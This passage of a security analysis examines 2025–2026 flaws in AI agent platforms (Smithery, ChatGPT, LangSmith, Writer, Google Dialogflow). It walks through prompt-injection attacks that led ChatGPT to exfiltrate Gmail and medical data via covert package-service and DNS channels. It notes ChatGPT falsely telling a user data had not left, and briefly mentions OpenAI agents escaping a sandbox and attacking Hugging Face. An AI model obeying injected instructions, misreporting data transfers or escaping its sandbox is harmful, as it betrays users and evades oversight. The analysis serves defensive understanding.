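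From this one capture, GitGuardian infers that an attacker could have done the same on all the hosted servers and taken the secrets of thousands of clients for hundreds of services. The claim that an attacker could have reached all the servers is well supported, because the token's privileges covered the whole account. The number of secrets is much less certain. The figure of 3,243 counts apps, including some of Smithery's own. One author may publish several servers, a server may have hundreds of users or none, and some servers need no key. GitGuardian gives no count of users or keys, so there is no way to calculate the number of exposed credentials, N, for this case.

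The number of keys captured also depends on how long the attacker listens, because monitoring catches only the keys that arrive while it runs. Suppose a server has 100 users, each with a different key, who connect at random times, once a day on average (these figures are invented). An hour of monitoring would catch about 4 keys, a day about 63 and a week nearly all of them.

Some of the apps in the account belonged to Smithery's own infrastructure. If any of them could read the saved profiles, an attacker could have collected stored keys all at once, without waiting. GitGuardian does not report testing whether they could, and this is the largest unknown in any estimate of the possible damage.

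The keys would also have varied in value. A thief with a search key can run searches at the owner's expense. But in one example from Smithery's documentation, each user gives the server a database connection string, which typically contains the database password.

According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers log in to outside services with long-lived API keys of this sort, although the protocol's official guidance recommends OAuth. Short-lived OAuth tokens would limit the damage, but keeping many customers' credentials in one place would still be risky. GitGuardian acknowledges this by pointing to the Salesloft thefts of 2025, in which attackers used OAuth tokens that one supplier held for its customers.

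### Prompt injection as a later stage

The researchers filled in a settings field, and ordinary build software acted on it. No language model took part in the attack up to this point, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference.

An attacker who controls a server could attempt prompt injection, for example by adding instructions to a search result, because agents pass the server's replies to a model. GitGuardian lists this as a threat without demonstrating it, and says the consequences would depend on the agent's environment. They could range from the disclosure of sensitive information to commands running on the user's own computer. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a paper on how data moves through MCP software, describes a case in which outside content enters through a retrieval tool and reaches a dangerous operation only several steps later, so checking only the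 retrieval step could miss the danger.

An injection of this kind would give the attacker more than the keys that users had sent to the compromised server. Agents often connect to several MCP servers in one session, so an instruction hidden in a reply from a search server on Smithery could lead the agent to forward messages through an email server run by another company. The attacker could then act through the email account even though its credential had never passed through Smithery. Users of servers that need no key would also be at risk.

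### The fix and the question of earlier misuse

GitGuardian discovered the path flaw on 10 June 2025 and had the complete attack working by 13 June, when it reported the flaw to Smithery. Smithery acknowledged the report that day, deployed a partial fix and replaced the token on 14 June, and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian praised the speed of this response and published its account on 15 October.

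GitGuardian also states that there was no evidence of exploitation, but doesn't say who looked for it or in which records. *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025), in the trade publication SC Media, repeats the finding and includes no comment from Smithery. Smithery's build records might show earlier submissions whose path led outside their own folder, and Fly.io's records might show the token being used from unfamiliar addresses. Unless someone searched records like these, an attacker could have used the flaw before June without being detected.

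Replacing the token shut out anyone who had copied it, but it would not have cancelled any user API keys that an attacker had already collected. Without a warning, the owners of those keys would have had little reason to replace them. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a real attack in which someone used a flaw in a German web host's MCP server to read customers' session tokens and compromise 56 customer projects.

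### Smithery's later design

On 14 January 2026, Smithery (2026) announced that it would end free hosting on 1 March and was rebuilding its hosting platform from scratch. It blamed "architectural constraints" that kept it from offering a good enough experience. The announcement doesn't mention the flaw, so it isn't evidence that the flaw prompted the changes. Arcade, which sells a platform for running agents' actions, has since announced that it acquired Smithery.

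Smithery now invites authors to host their servers elsewhere and list them in the registry, with a Smithery gateway forwarding users' requests. It also still accepts uploads of JavaScript code to run as hosted servers. A stolen token like the one in the 2025 case would be far less useful against a server hosted elsewhere, because Smithery's cloud account doesn't control the author's machines.

The author then has to secure the server, and many don't do it well. *Exposed by Design* notes that popular hosting platforms give each server a public address without requiring authentication, that OAuth is optional in MCP, and that many servers have no authentication. By May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints.

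Users' keys also still pass through Smithery. In the 2026 version of *Session Configuration*, Smithery explains that its gateway passes users' settings to the author's server, and recommends putting secrets in request headers, which keeps them out of web addresses and so out of many logs. The secrets are still visible to the gateway, so an attacker who gained control of it could read the keys for many authors' servers.

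## ChatGPT, 2026: a package service that linked containers of different accounts

The containers in which ChatGPT runs code held a credential for downloading software packages. It was much weaker than the token on Smithery's build machine, which controlled every hosted server, but it could still be used to pass data between different customers' accounts. Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, published this finding on 8 September 2026. In its demonstration, someone using one ChatGPT account obtained email from a Gmail mailbox connected to another user's account.

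Data crossed from one tenant to another, but only in a demonstration. The method combined a design fault in OpenAI's systems with prompt injection, which the Smithery attack didn't need. OpenAI closed the channel before Check Point published.

### The package service

ChatGPT starts a container when a task involves running code, such as analysing a spreadsheet. The container has no direct connection to the internet or to other users' containers, but the code often needs libraries that aren't installed. Willison (2026), a software developer who tried the container in January, found that it blocked web requests from ordinary code but let the package installers pip and npm fetch libraries through internal proxies.

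Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, identifies the service behind this as JFrog Artifactory, which companies use to store and distribute software packages. OpenAI ran an internal copy that cached libraries from public sites, so the containers could install them without contacting those sites.

Artifactory can also attach properties to anything it stores. A property is a label with a name and a value, which a company might use to record who approved a package. A container only needs read access to Artifactory to install a library, but the credentials in ChatGPT's containers also let them write properties. Every account's containers could read the same properties, so one account could read text that another had attached to a cached library.

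Check Point confirmed this by writing a property from one account and reading it from a second. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the company's description of the result as a "shared clipboard" between containers. The sending container could split data too long for one property across several, and the receiving container could reassemble it.

IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* points out that the researchers didn't need a stolen password or extra privileges, because the containers already held the necessary credentials. They also didn't have to break out of a container, so putting each one in a microVM would not have stopped them.

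Any internal service can link tenants in this way if one tenant's requests can change something that another tenant can detect. This is hard to rule out completely. A package service that refuses all writes still stores a copy when a container requests a library that isn't in the service's cache. Another tenant could in principle notice that the library now arrives faster. This signal might carry one bit per library, so it would be far less useful to an attacker than a property that holds ordinary text.

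### How the attacker reached another user's Gmail

The shared properties let two containers exchange messages, but to control someone else's container, the attacker also had to get instructions into the victim's ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do it. The victim could paste in a prompt written by the attacker, open a shared conversation that contained the instructions, or use a custom GPT configured with them. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files for other people to use. It is a kind of skill, so in the third case the attacker has written a malicious skill.

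The attack then went as follows.

1. From their own account, the attacker wrote a command into a property on the package service.
2. The victim's session took in the attacker's text, which told ChatGPT to look for commands there.
3. The victim sent an ordinary message.
4. While working on the answer, ChatGPT fetched the command and carried it out. In the demonstration, this meant retrieving email from the victim's connected Gmail account.
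5. ChatGPT left the email on the package service as another property and gave the victim a normal answer.
6. The attacker's container read the property.

Steps 4 and 5 took place within a single turn of the victim's conversation.

The planted text didn't have to mention Gmail, because the command came separately. An attacker could decide what to ask for after gaining influence over the victim's session, and could ask for something else after seeing the first result. If the channel had only carried data out, the attacker would have had to put the whole task in the planted text and guess in advance what was worth taking.

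The attacker also didn't need a server to receive the email. It travelled from the victim's container to the package service and then to the attacker's container, all inside OpenAI's systems, so a filter on internet traffic would have had nothing to block. Any other account's container that looked up the same property could have read the email too. Divya mentions that the data could be in Base64, but anyone can decode that, so an attacker who wanted to keep the stolen mail to themselves would have had to encrypt it.

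The victim saw an ordinary reply and a small "Talked to Gmail" notice. The notice appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mailbox, so an attentive user might have become suspicious but could not have refused. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting requires approval before a connected app performs an action. With this setting on, the victim would probably have seen a request to use Gmail for a question unrelated to email.

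An attacker could read a ChatGPT user's mail only if the user had already connected Gmail, had the attacker's text in their conversation and then sent a message. In the shared-conversation version, the hidden task started when the victim sent a message, not when they opened the conversation. These are everyday actions, though, and a popular custom GPT could have exposed many users to the attack.

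Check Point says an attacker might also have reached Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub, along with uploaded files and chat history. This is plausible because the channel could carry any text, but the demonstration covered only Gmail. What ChatGPT can do in each service also depends on the permissions the user has granted. We can't know from a successful demonstration how often ChatGPT would have followed the planted instructions.

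### The design fault and the prompt injection

| Stage | What happened | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's text enters the session | The victim pastes a prompt, opens a shared conversation or uses a custom GPT | Ordinary features of ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT follows the text | It looks for a command that the victim never gave | Prompt injection |
| The command arrives | The victim's container reads a property written from the attacker's account | Design fault |
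| ChatGPT reads the mailbox | It uses the victim's Gmail connection without asking first | Prompt injection, with a permission the victim had granted |
| The email reaches the attacker | The victim's container writes a property and the attacker's container reads it | Design fault |

The design fault was that containers could write properties in the package service, and all accounts shared those properties. OpenAI could have prevented the crossing between accounts by changing either choice. Both are ordinary access control problems, and would be faults even in a system without a language model.

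If ChatGPT had ignored the planted text, two accounts could still have exchanged messages through the properties, but only if both took part. The attacker could not have made the victim's session fetch email and store it there. With prompt injection alone, the attacker could have made ChatGPT read the mailbox but would have needed another way to get the contents out.

In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, which eSecurity Planet describes as a precedent for Check Point's attack. A malicious email contained hidden instructions for Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes reports. When the agent had access to the user's Gmail, it followed the instructions, collected sensitive information from the inbox and sent it to a server that the attacker controlled. The victim didn't have to open a shared conversation or paste anything, because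 the instructions arrived by email. The new element in Check Point's attack was the route between accounts.

### Access without a stolen credential

The attacker used the victim's access to the mailbox without ever obtaining a password or token for it. ChatGPT read the email through the connection the victim had set up, and the attacker received only the results. Each side also used the package credential that its own container already had, so no credential passed between the two accounts.

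N, the number of exposed credentials, would therefore be zero for this attack, even though an outsider could read someone's private mail. A provider that judged the damage by N alone would miss this breach of privacy. An attacker might also have found credentials in the mail, since mailboxes can contain passwords and password-reset links.

Closing the package service ended the attacker's access at once for every victim. No user had to change a password, because the attacker had used the victims' access without stealing their credentials. The fix at Smithery, by contrast, left any stolen API keys working. Even after the package service closed, an attacker would still have any email they had already read.

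Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", because an outsider persuades it to misuse its legitimate access. Check Point also warns that other companies' assistants may have the same weakness. This warning is a good reason to examine them, but the ChatGPT finding is not evidence that any other platform has a writable service of this kind.

### The March finding: a way out through name lookups

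Some months earlier, Check Point had found another channel out of the same containers, which led to the public internet instead of another ChatGPT account. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes it.

OpenAI had restricted the obvious ways for data to leave. ChatGPT's web search wouldn't send sensitive parts of a conversation in a web address. Code in the container couldn't connect to outside servers. Custom GPTs could send data to other companies' services through Actions, but only after the user saw the destination and the data and approved the transfer.

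The containers could still use the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into a server's numeric address. If a lookup service has no stored answer, it forwards the query until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that server and see the names in the queries it receives. The researchers put pieces of the conversation at the front of such names, so the lookups carried them to the server. The server's answers could carry data back to the container. The block on outside connections didn't apply because the container never connected directly to the attacker's server.

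Each lookup can carry very little data because a domain name has room for only about 250 characters. If 200 of them encode data using a 32-character alphabet, one lookup holds 125 bytes, or about 20 English words. A 1,000-character summary would take 8 lookups, while a one-megabyte file would take 8,000. A language model makes this limit matter less, because an attacker can tell it to read a long document and send only the important part. Check Point's demonstration did something similar with medical data.

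For that demonstration, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, described some symptoms and received an assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. ChatGPT showed no warning, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it replied that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, there was no warning because the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it didn't recognise the lookups as an external transfer. This may also explain the false answer.

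People who build custom GPTs can't normally see the conversations that others have with them. The attack got around this restriction and passed data from one customer to another, but only from a GPT's users to its builder. An attacker without a custom GPT could have published a prompt and hoped that people would paste it into ChatGPT. Check Point suggests advertising the prompt as a productivity aid or a trick to unlock paid features, which would also give users a reason to accept strange-looking text. Once a user had pasted it, every later message in the conversation could leak.

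The researchers also used the channel to run commands inside the container and receive the output. These commands went straight to the container without passing through the model's safety checks, so once the channel was running, the attacker no longer needed the model to agree to each request. The output never appeared in the chat. This access covers whatever is in the container, such as uploaded files. Reading a connected mailbox, as in the September attack, would presumably still require ChatGPT to use its Gmail connection.

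In both cases, OpenAI had blocked direct connections but still let the containers use a service they needed for ordinary work. The first attack required a domain and a server on the internet, which leave traces that a network monitor might catch, while the second required only another ChatGPT account.

### What OpenAI said and changed

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the cause of the first problem internally. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March. *Yksi prompt riitti*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN, reports that there were no signs anyone had exploited the flaw, but doesn't say who checked.

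OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory instance the researchers had used for the September finding. This supports Check Point's basic account but does not confirm every step of the attack. It also does not show how the containers now get their packages or whether any replacement keeps tenants apart.

Willison's experiments show that the containers were already getting packages through internal proxies in January, before OpenAI finished fixing the name lookups. The February fix therefore closed one route, but the containers could still reach at least one other service. It's unclear whether they could already write properties to that service. An agent later used name lookups to get out of an OpenAI training sandbox, but that was a different environment, so the incident isn't evidence that the fix to ChatGPT failed.

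Neither change prevents prompt injection. OpenAI has said the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News (2026) after the March finding that people shouldn't assume AI tools are secure by default. Check Point sells products to companies that worry about this, so its general advice deserves more caution than the technical findings.

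In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security evaluation also used a package service to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Researchers have since found other ways to take data from ChatGPT users. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's previews of web pages that let an attacker's code run in the browser session of any signed-in user who opened a shared conversation. The code could act as that user and read their private conversations, even if they never sent a message. OpenAI fixed this on 26 October. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports another preview flaw, also fixed, that let crafted content send chat data out despite Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

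## LangSmith and Writer, 2026: acting as another customer without leaving the sandbox

The LangSmith Agent Builder attack required no action from the victim, unlike the ChatGPT attack, which worked only if the victim let the attacker's text into a conversation. In February 2026, a researcher showed that one user could start an agent, have the platform record the run as someone else's, and read that person's Slack messages. A flaw in Writer, a platform that supplies AI agents to large companies, could give an attacker another customer's login after a single click.

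Researchers found both flaws, and both are now fixed. In each case the platform lost track of which customer it was serving.

### One application for every user's agents

LangSmith belongs to LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Agent Builder, since renamed LangSmith Fleet, lets people create agents without writing code. A user might write instructions for planning the day, connect Google Calendar and Slack, and have the agent post a schedule at 8 every morning.

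0xn3va's *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* explains that all users' agents there run on the same code. Creating an agent creates an assistant, a stored group of settings that determines which instructions and tools the code uses. The platform stores each conversation separately as a thread, and a run applies one assistant to one thread. Because a single application holds everyone's assistants and threads, it has to keep them separate by user. It labels each assistant with the IDs of its owner and the owner's tenant, and checks these labels when someone asks to use or change the assistant.

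The agents reach outside services through an MCP server that LangChain runs. For some services, the user saves an API key, which the server fetches each time the agent calls a tool. For others, the user approves an OAuth connection once, and the server can obtain new access tokens until the user removes the connection. To determine whose connections to use, the server reads a service key, a short-lived signed token that names an organisation, a tenant and a user. The server is much like a credential proxy, since the agent can use Slack without holding the Slack token.

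When a user starts a run, the platform checks their login, writes their identity into the run's configuration and saves the configuration in a database. A worker process later picks up the run, reads the saved identity and acts as that user. Saving the identity is convenient because the worker may start some time after the request arrives, but anyone who can change the saved identity can choose whose accounts the agent will use.

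### How the four weaknesses combined

The platform always overwrote the identity field with the details of whoever had logged in, so the researcher couldn't just enter another user's name. But it didn't check the rest of the configuration against a fixed list of permitted fields, so it saved whatever else the request contained, including fields it didn't use.

The second weakness was in a clean-up step that removed null characters (invisible characters with the value zero) just before saving, because the database can't store them. The researcher sent an extra copy of the section that holds the identity, with a null character in the section's name. The two sections still had different names when the platform filled in the true identity, but the clean-up made the names identical. When two entries have the same name, the database keeps only the last one, which was the researcher's.

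The worker now treated the run as the victim's, but the agent still couldn't use the victim's Slack connection. The MCP server required a service key naming the victim before it would allow that, and the researcher couldn't sign one.

The attacker could get around this problem by using the platform's renewal code. Service keys last only about five minutes, so the worker replaces them during longer runs. To decide whether to replace a key, the code read its expiry date without verifying its signature. If the date had passed or was close, the code issued a new key for the user named in the run. An attacker could therefore use an expired fake key to make the platform issue a genuine one for the victim.

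The researcher had to place the fake key carefully, because the worker also needed a valid login to collect the agent's resources at the start. Agent Builder lets users add their own MCP servers and specify what to send with each request. The researcher added LangChain's own server as a custom server and attached the fake key to it. The run started with the researcher's real login and switched to the victim's identity when the agent loaded its tools.

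The first full attempt still failed, with an error that the agent's tool didn't exist. The list of tools was in files belonging to the researcher's assistant. The worker fetched those files through an internal connection that skipped the login check and took the current user from the run. That user was now the victim, who didn't have permission to open the researcher's assistant, so the platform denied the request.

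The fourth weakness removed this obstacle. The platform let only an assistant's owner update it, but didn't stop the owner from changing the ownership IDs to someone else's. The researcher started a run with a ten-second delay and, during the delay, transferred the assistant and its thread to the victim. The agent then returned messages from the victim's Slack channel.

The victim was an account that the researcher had connected to Slack for the test, so the attack crossed between tenants, but only as a demonstration.

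Correcting either of the first two weaknesses would have protected the identity field. Stricter ownership rules would have stopped this version of the attack at the last step. Verifying the key's signature might not have been enough, because, as 0xn3va notes, a genuine key from an earlier run could have worked if the attacker used it in the last minute before it expired. The new key's user came from the run, regardless of the user in the old key. A safe renewal would also have to confirm that both keys belong to the same user.

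### What the attacker needed and could reach

The attacker needed an account and the victim's user and tenant IDs. Needing those IDs makes it hard to attack every customer at once, but it does little to protect any particular customer, because IDs aren't usually treated as secrets. ZeroPath, a security vendor, makes this point about a flaw in the agent platform AutoGPT that let an attacker take over a chat session using only its ID. Nobody could guess such an ID, but IDs leak through shared links, support tickets, server logs and screen sharing. 0xn3va does not say how an attacker would get the IDs for LangSmith.

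With the IDs, an attacker could have used Slack and any other service the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Calendar or GitHub. LangSmith attached these connections to the user's account rather than to particular agents, so if a user had connected Gmail for one agent and GitHub for another, the attacker's agent could have used both. If each connection had belonged to a single agent, the agent that the researcher transferred to the victim would have had no connections, and an attacker would have needed a way to run one of the victim's own agents.

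As in the ChatGPT case, the attacker could have used the victim's authority without seeing the credentials. The platform renewed service keys only for LangChain's own MCP server and had switched renewal off for user-run servers, so the victim's new key didn't go to a machine the attacker controlled.

0xn3va reported the attack to LangChain on 6 February 2026. LangChain applied a fix within hours and paid a bounty on 7 March. According to the researcher, LangChain confirmed that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. The researcher doesn't say how LangChain checked, but the run records alone would have been unreliable evidence because the database kept the false identity and discarded the true one. The record of a malicious run would have listed the victim as the person who started it. To find such a run, LangChain would have had to compare the saved runs with separate login records,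 or look for assistants whose owner had changed. Slack's logs would have shown requests through a connection the victim had approved.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a program that converts documents has permission to write to a company's billing file, which its users may not access. A user asks it to convert a letter and save the result to the billing file. The program overwrites the bills because the computer checks only the program's permissions. The program is a confused deputy because it used its own permissions to do something the user could not.

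LangSmith had three such deputies in a row. The worker could run an agent as any user, the renewal code could issue a key for any user, and the MCP server could use any user's connections. The worker accepted a false identity that the attacker had put in the saved run, and the renewal code accepted a fake key that seemed to have expired. The renewal code then issued a genuine key for the user named in the run, so the MCP server accepted it. Every credential in the resulting request to Slack was valid, so Slack had no basis for rejecting it.

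This type of confused deputy doesn't depend on a language model. In the experiments by Baig and colleagues, text the model read influenced which tenant it named in a request. In LangSmith, the attacker was the agent's user and openly asked it to read Slack, so there was no prompt injection to resist. The error over whose Slack to read had already occurred in ordinary software.

Their remedy of taking the tenant from a signed credential would still apply. LangSmith could sign the user's identity together with the run's ID when it saves the run, and the worker could start only if the signature matched. An attacker who replaced the identity would then need a new signature. Including the run's ID would prevent an attacker from reusing a signed identity copied from one of the victim's runs.

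### Writer's agent previews

In the Writer case, the attacker obtained a session token, the credential a website gives a user's browser when they log in. The browser sends the token with later requests so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each one. Anyone who copies it can usually act as that user until the session ends.

On 7 July 2026, The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security* page reported that previews of agents on Writer could leak these tokens from one tenant to another. Sand Security, which found the flaw, named it WriteOut. The victim only had to click once. With the victim's account, an attacker could read private chats and documents, credentials for language models, and data about the customer's agents, private models and connectors, which link Writer to other software.

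Previews are risky on a shared platform because an agent's author controls what the preview contains, and it opens in another person's signed-in browser. Websites that display material from strangers often serve it from a separate web address so that the browser treats it as a different site and keeps it away from the main site's login.

Sand Security says that an outsider could take over any organisation on Writer with "nothing more than a link". This is possible but depends on who opens the link, because the attacker gets only that user's rights. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 5 are administrators (these figures are invented). If 10 users chosen at random open the link, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is an administrator. If the attacker knows who the administrators are and sends the link only to them, and each has a 10% chance of opening it, the chance that at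 least one does is about 41%. A mass mailing would mostly yield ordinary accounts, but these could still be valuable because an employee's chats may contain confidential documents.

The Hacker News describes the flaw as patched and presents it as a research finding, not an attack on a real customer. Writer's *Vulnerability disclosure program* (2024) sets a target of three business days for a first response to a report, while the time to a fix depends on the problem's severity and complexity.

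A patch alone would not have ended an attacker's access, because a token copied earlier could remain valid. To be safe, a provider also has to end all existing sessions, which forces everyone to log in again. It then has to consider the model credentials, which an attacker could have copied while inside an account and which keep working after the session ends. LangSmith's users didn't have this problem, because the demonstrated attack gave the attacker no credential to keep.

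### Where each platform decided who the user was

Two other agent platforms, AutoGPT and Langflow, had related flaws in 2026. ZeroPath described the flaw in AutoGPT. Langflow is a tool for building AI applications out of connected steps called flows. According to the newsletter The Operator's Brief, Langflow looked up a flow by its identifier and ran it without checking that the person asking owned it.

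| Platform | What the platform relied on | What the attacker needed | What the victim had to do | What the attacker gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangSmith Agent Builder | The identity saved with the run | An account and the victim's user and tenant IDs | Nothing | Use of all the victim's connected services |
| Writer | A session token | A way to get a link to the victim | Open the link | The victim's account, with any administrator rights |
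| AutoGPT | The ID of a chat session | That ID | Nothing, once the ID had leaked | The chat history, with the victim locked out |
| Langflow | The identifier of a flow | An account and the identifier | Nothing | The ability to run the victim's flow |

Of the three systems that could be attacked without the victim clicking anything, LangSmith had the most careful design. It checked the login, recorded the user and compared owners, so the researcher had to combine four mistakes to get past it, while in Langflow one missing check was enough. The LangSmith attack could do more harm, though, because the identity saved with a run gave access to all of a person's connections, while a Langflow identifier selected a single flow.

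The Operator's Brief reports that researchers at Sysdig, a security company, saw attackers exploiting the Langflow flaw from 25 June. The attackers added a component that ran commands on the server and downloaded more malware. Their activity was consistent with mining cryptocurrency, adding machines to a botnet and collecting cloud keys and database passwords. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to install the fix by 10 July. The attackers seem to have wanted the server and its credentials more than any particular user's flow. The attacks are therefore evidence that people exploit authorization flaws in agent platforms, but not that anyone has used one to impersonate a chosen customer.

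A platform can also misidentify a user because of where a request comes from. SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover* covers three flaws that Oasis Research found in Paperclip, which manages agents and their credentials. The most serious let an attacker raise an account's privileges, import a malicious agent configuration and run code on the server. Another was in Paperclip's local development mode, which treated every request to the computer's internal address as coming from an administrator. A web page open in the user's browser could reach that address, which was assumed to be available only to trusted programs on the same computer.

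LangSmith's internal connection relied on a similar assumption. It skipped the login check because the request came from the platform's own worker, and it took the user's identity from the run. In the attack, the worker sent a request with an identity the attacker had supplied.

### Why a stronger sandbox would not have helped

In the LangSmith attack, the agent called the tools that Agent Builder provides, through the server that LangChain intended it to use. The researcher didn't need to run code on the worker, read another process's memory or reach the host. Putting every run in its own microVM wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the microVM would have received the same saved record with the same false identity, and the agent inside would have read the same Slack messages.

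Limiting which keys each worker could obtain would have been more useful. If each tenant had had a separate worker whose credential could obtain service keys only for that tenant, a run that named a victim in another tenant would have failed when the worker requested a key. An attacker could still have impersonated a colleague in the same tenant, but not another customer. The same reasoning applies to the broad default identity that Google gave its hosted agents.

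Which defense would help Writer depends on how the token reached the attacker. If the preview's content took it from the victim's browser, a stronger sandbox around the agent on Writer's servers would have made no difference, because the token was never inside that sandbox. Serving previews from a separate address would help in that case. If Writer's servers passed the token to the agent, code in the sandbox could have read it without escaping, and withholding the token from the agent would help. The Hacker News calls WriteOut a failure of session isolation, which means keeping one user's login separate from another's. This is a different task from keeping code away from the host.

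Writer does use isolated machines for at least one product. Semafor's *Startup Writer builds corporate AI agent that doesn't go off script* describes Action Agent, which creates virtual computers on demand and lets the AI act freely on them, because the same freedom would be dangerous on an employee's laptop. This protects the laptop from the agent's mistakes but doesn't determine who may log in to the account that controls the agent. There's also no indication that the previews ran on these virtual computers.

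Some flaws do depend on the sandbox's strength. In August 2026, researchers disclosed one in isolated-vm, a library with nearly a million downloads a week that runs untrusted JavaScript in separate compartments of one process. According to The Hacker News, code could escape its compartment and possibly run commands on the host. If a platform used isolated-vm to separate tenants, giving each tenant its own microVM would limit the damage from such an escape, but the platform would still have to give each microVM the right tenant's identity.

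## Google's hosted agents: a shared execution environment and an overly broad identity

LangSmith ran every customer's agents in one application and relied on ownership labels to keep them apart. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources and permissions into projects, and two findings from 2026 showed that little separated the agents and data inside a project. In Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots, someone who could edit one chatbot could take over others. On Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, an agent could read every file in the project's storage. Security companies demonstrated both problems in their own test environments and did not reach another customer's data, although the Vertex AI demonstration reached restricted material belonging to Google.

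### The file that ran every agent's code

Companies use Dialogflow CX for customer support, financial services and health care. A developer guides the conversation with a playbook, which is a set of instructions for the model. The developer can also add code blocks, which are pieces of Python that call tools or check what a user typed. A code block is in effect a small skill, which the company usually writes itself.

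Google runs code blocks on Cloud Run, its service for hosting containers. Varonis, which sells data-security products, revealed in *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) that all agents with code blocks in the same project shared one Cloud Run environment. Google managed this environment, so customers could not inspect or configure it.

One Python file in the shared environment prepared and ran every code block. It first added setup code that gave the block access to the conversation so far, the session details and a function that makes the chatbot send a specified reply. Legitimate code blocks use these features too. The fault was that a code block could overwrite the Python file, because the disk was writable and the code ran under an account that could change system files.

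The researchers wrote a code block that replaced the file with their own version. From then on, their version ran whenever any agent in the environment used a code block. It could send each conversation to an outside server and make the chatbot ask the user to log in again. Anyone who complied would type their password into the conversation, where the attacker could read it. The request would come from the company's real chatbot and look like any other reply, but the model would not have generated it.

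Varonis says an attacker could control every agent in the project. The Hacker News limits this to agents with code blocks, which makes sense because the others never used the file. It's also unclear how long the control would have lasted. Cloud Run adds and removes containers as traffic changes, and a new container would normally start with a clean copy of the file, so an attacker might have had to overwrite it again.

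Making the file read-only would have stopped this attack. But if the agents' code also ran in a single process, one code block might still have interfered with the others through memory. Giving each agent its own environment would have prevented both problems. Varonis doesn't describe how Google's fix works.

### An editing permission that allowed code to run

The attacker needed the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission, which lets its holder edit playbooks. An administrator can grant it for a single agent and might reasonably give it to someone who writes the chatbot's text. But because playbooks can contain code blocks, the permission also let its holder run any Python program in the shared environment. Granting it for only one agent restricted which playbooks the holder could edit but did not restrict what their code could reach.

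A stranger on the internet would not have had this permission. The Hacker News concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. An attacker without the permission could also have written a malicious code block that a developer then copied in, though Varonis did not test this.

### Open network, reachable metadata service and missing log entries

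Code in the shared environment could connect to any server on the internet. Google Cloud's undated documentation page *Code blocks* says that code blocks cannot make remote calls directly, and gives a popular Python library as an example of what won't work. Varonis made such calls with one of Python's built-in libraries instead. The page also says that code blocks cannot contain objects that persist data, but the overwritten file remained in place after the code block finished. Varonis found no restrictions on the code, so if the documentation already listed these limits, the environment did not enforce them.

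The open network also made it possible to bypass VPC Service Controls, a perimeter that customers with sensitive data can put around their Google cloud services to stop data from leaving. The code blocks ran outside this perimeter, in a Google-managed environment. The researchers contacted an outside server from an agent that was supposed to be inside the perimeter, and could also receive commands from that server. They didn't need to overwrite the file to do this.

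The environment could also reach the metadata service, an internal address that, as on AWS, gives any program on the machine a short-lived token for the machine's identity. Cloud companies provide this service so that developers don't have to keep long-lived keys in files. The design is reasonable if the machine's owner trusts all the code on it, but here customers supplied the code and the identity belonged to Google.

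Varonis obtained a token for this identity, a Google-managed account. The account had few privileges, so the immediate danger was small. But if Google had later given it more rights, anyone able to run a code block could have used them.

Customers would have had trouble detecting the overwrite because Google's logging service recorded neither the change to the file nor the injected code. After the overwrite, the attacker could restore the original code block, so the playbook would look normal in the console while the altered file kept running. Audit logs could still show that someone had updated the playbook, but not exactly what had changed. Inserting and then removing a code block would leave two updates, possibly close together. Varonis recommends looking for updates by unusual users, from unfamiliar addresses or at odd times, and checking failed requests for error messages that malicious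 code might have caused.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. Varonis knows of no exploitation before the fix. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, a Google Cloud spokesperson says the company has "no known indication of customer compromise." The spokesperson doesn't say which records Google searched. This matters because customers' own logs would not have shown the overwrite.

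The spokesperson also told Axios that "no customer action is required", while Varonis says that it and Google both recommend an audit. Both statements can be true if the spokesperson meant only the fix. Google repaired its own service, so customers have nothing to install, but they would still have to check their logs for signs of earlier misuse.

### When several clients share a project

The demonstrated attack spread only between agents in one customer's project. If a company runs only its own chatbots, a dishonest employee or a stolen developer account could expose other departments' conversations. That would be a serious breach but not a cross-tenant failure.

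The project boundary offers less protection if the customer is itself a provider. Suppose an agency builds chatbots for 12 clients and keeps them all in one project. Google treats the agency as a single tenant, but each client expects its conversations to stay private. If the agency let an employee of one client edit that client's chatbot, the employee could have used Rogue Agent to read and alter the other 11 clients' conversations. The same would apply to a software company that runs a chatbot for each of its business customers.

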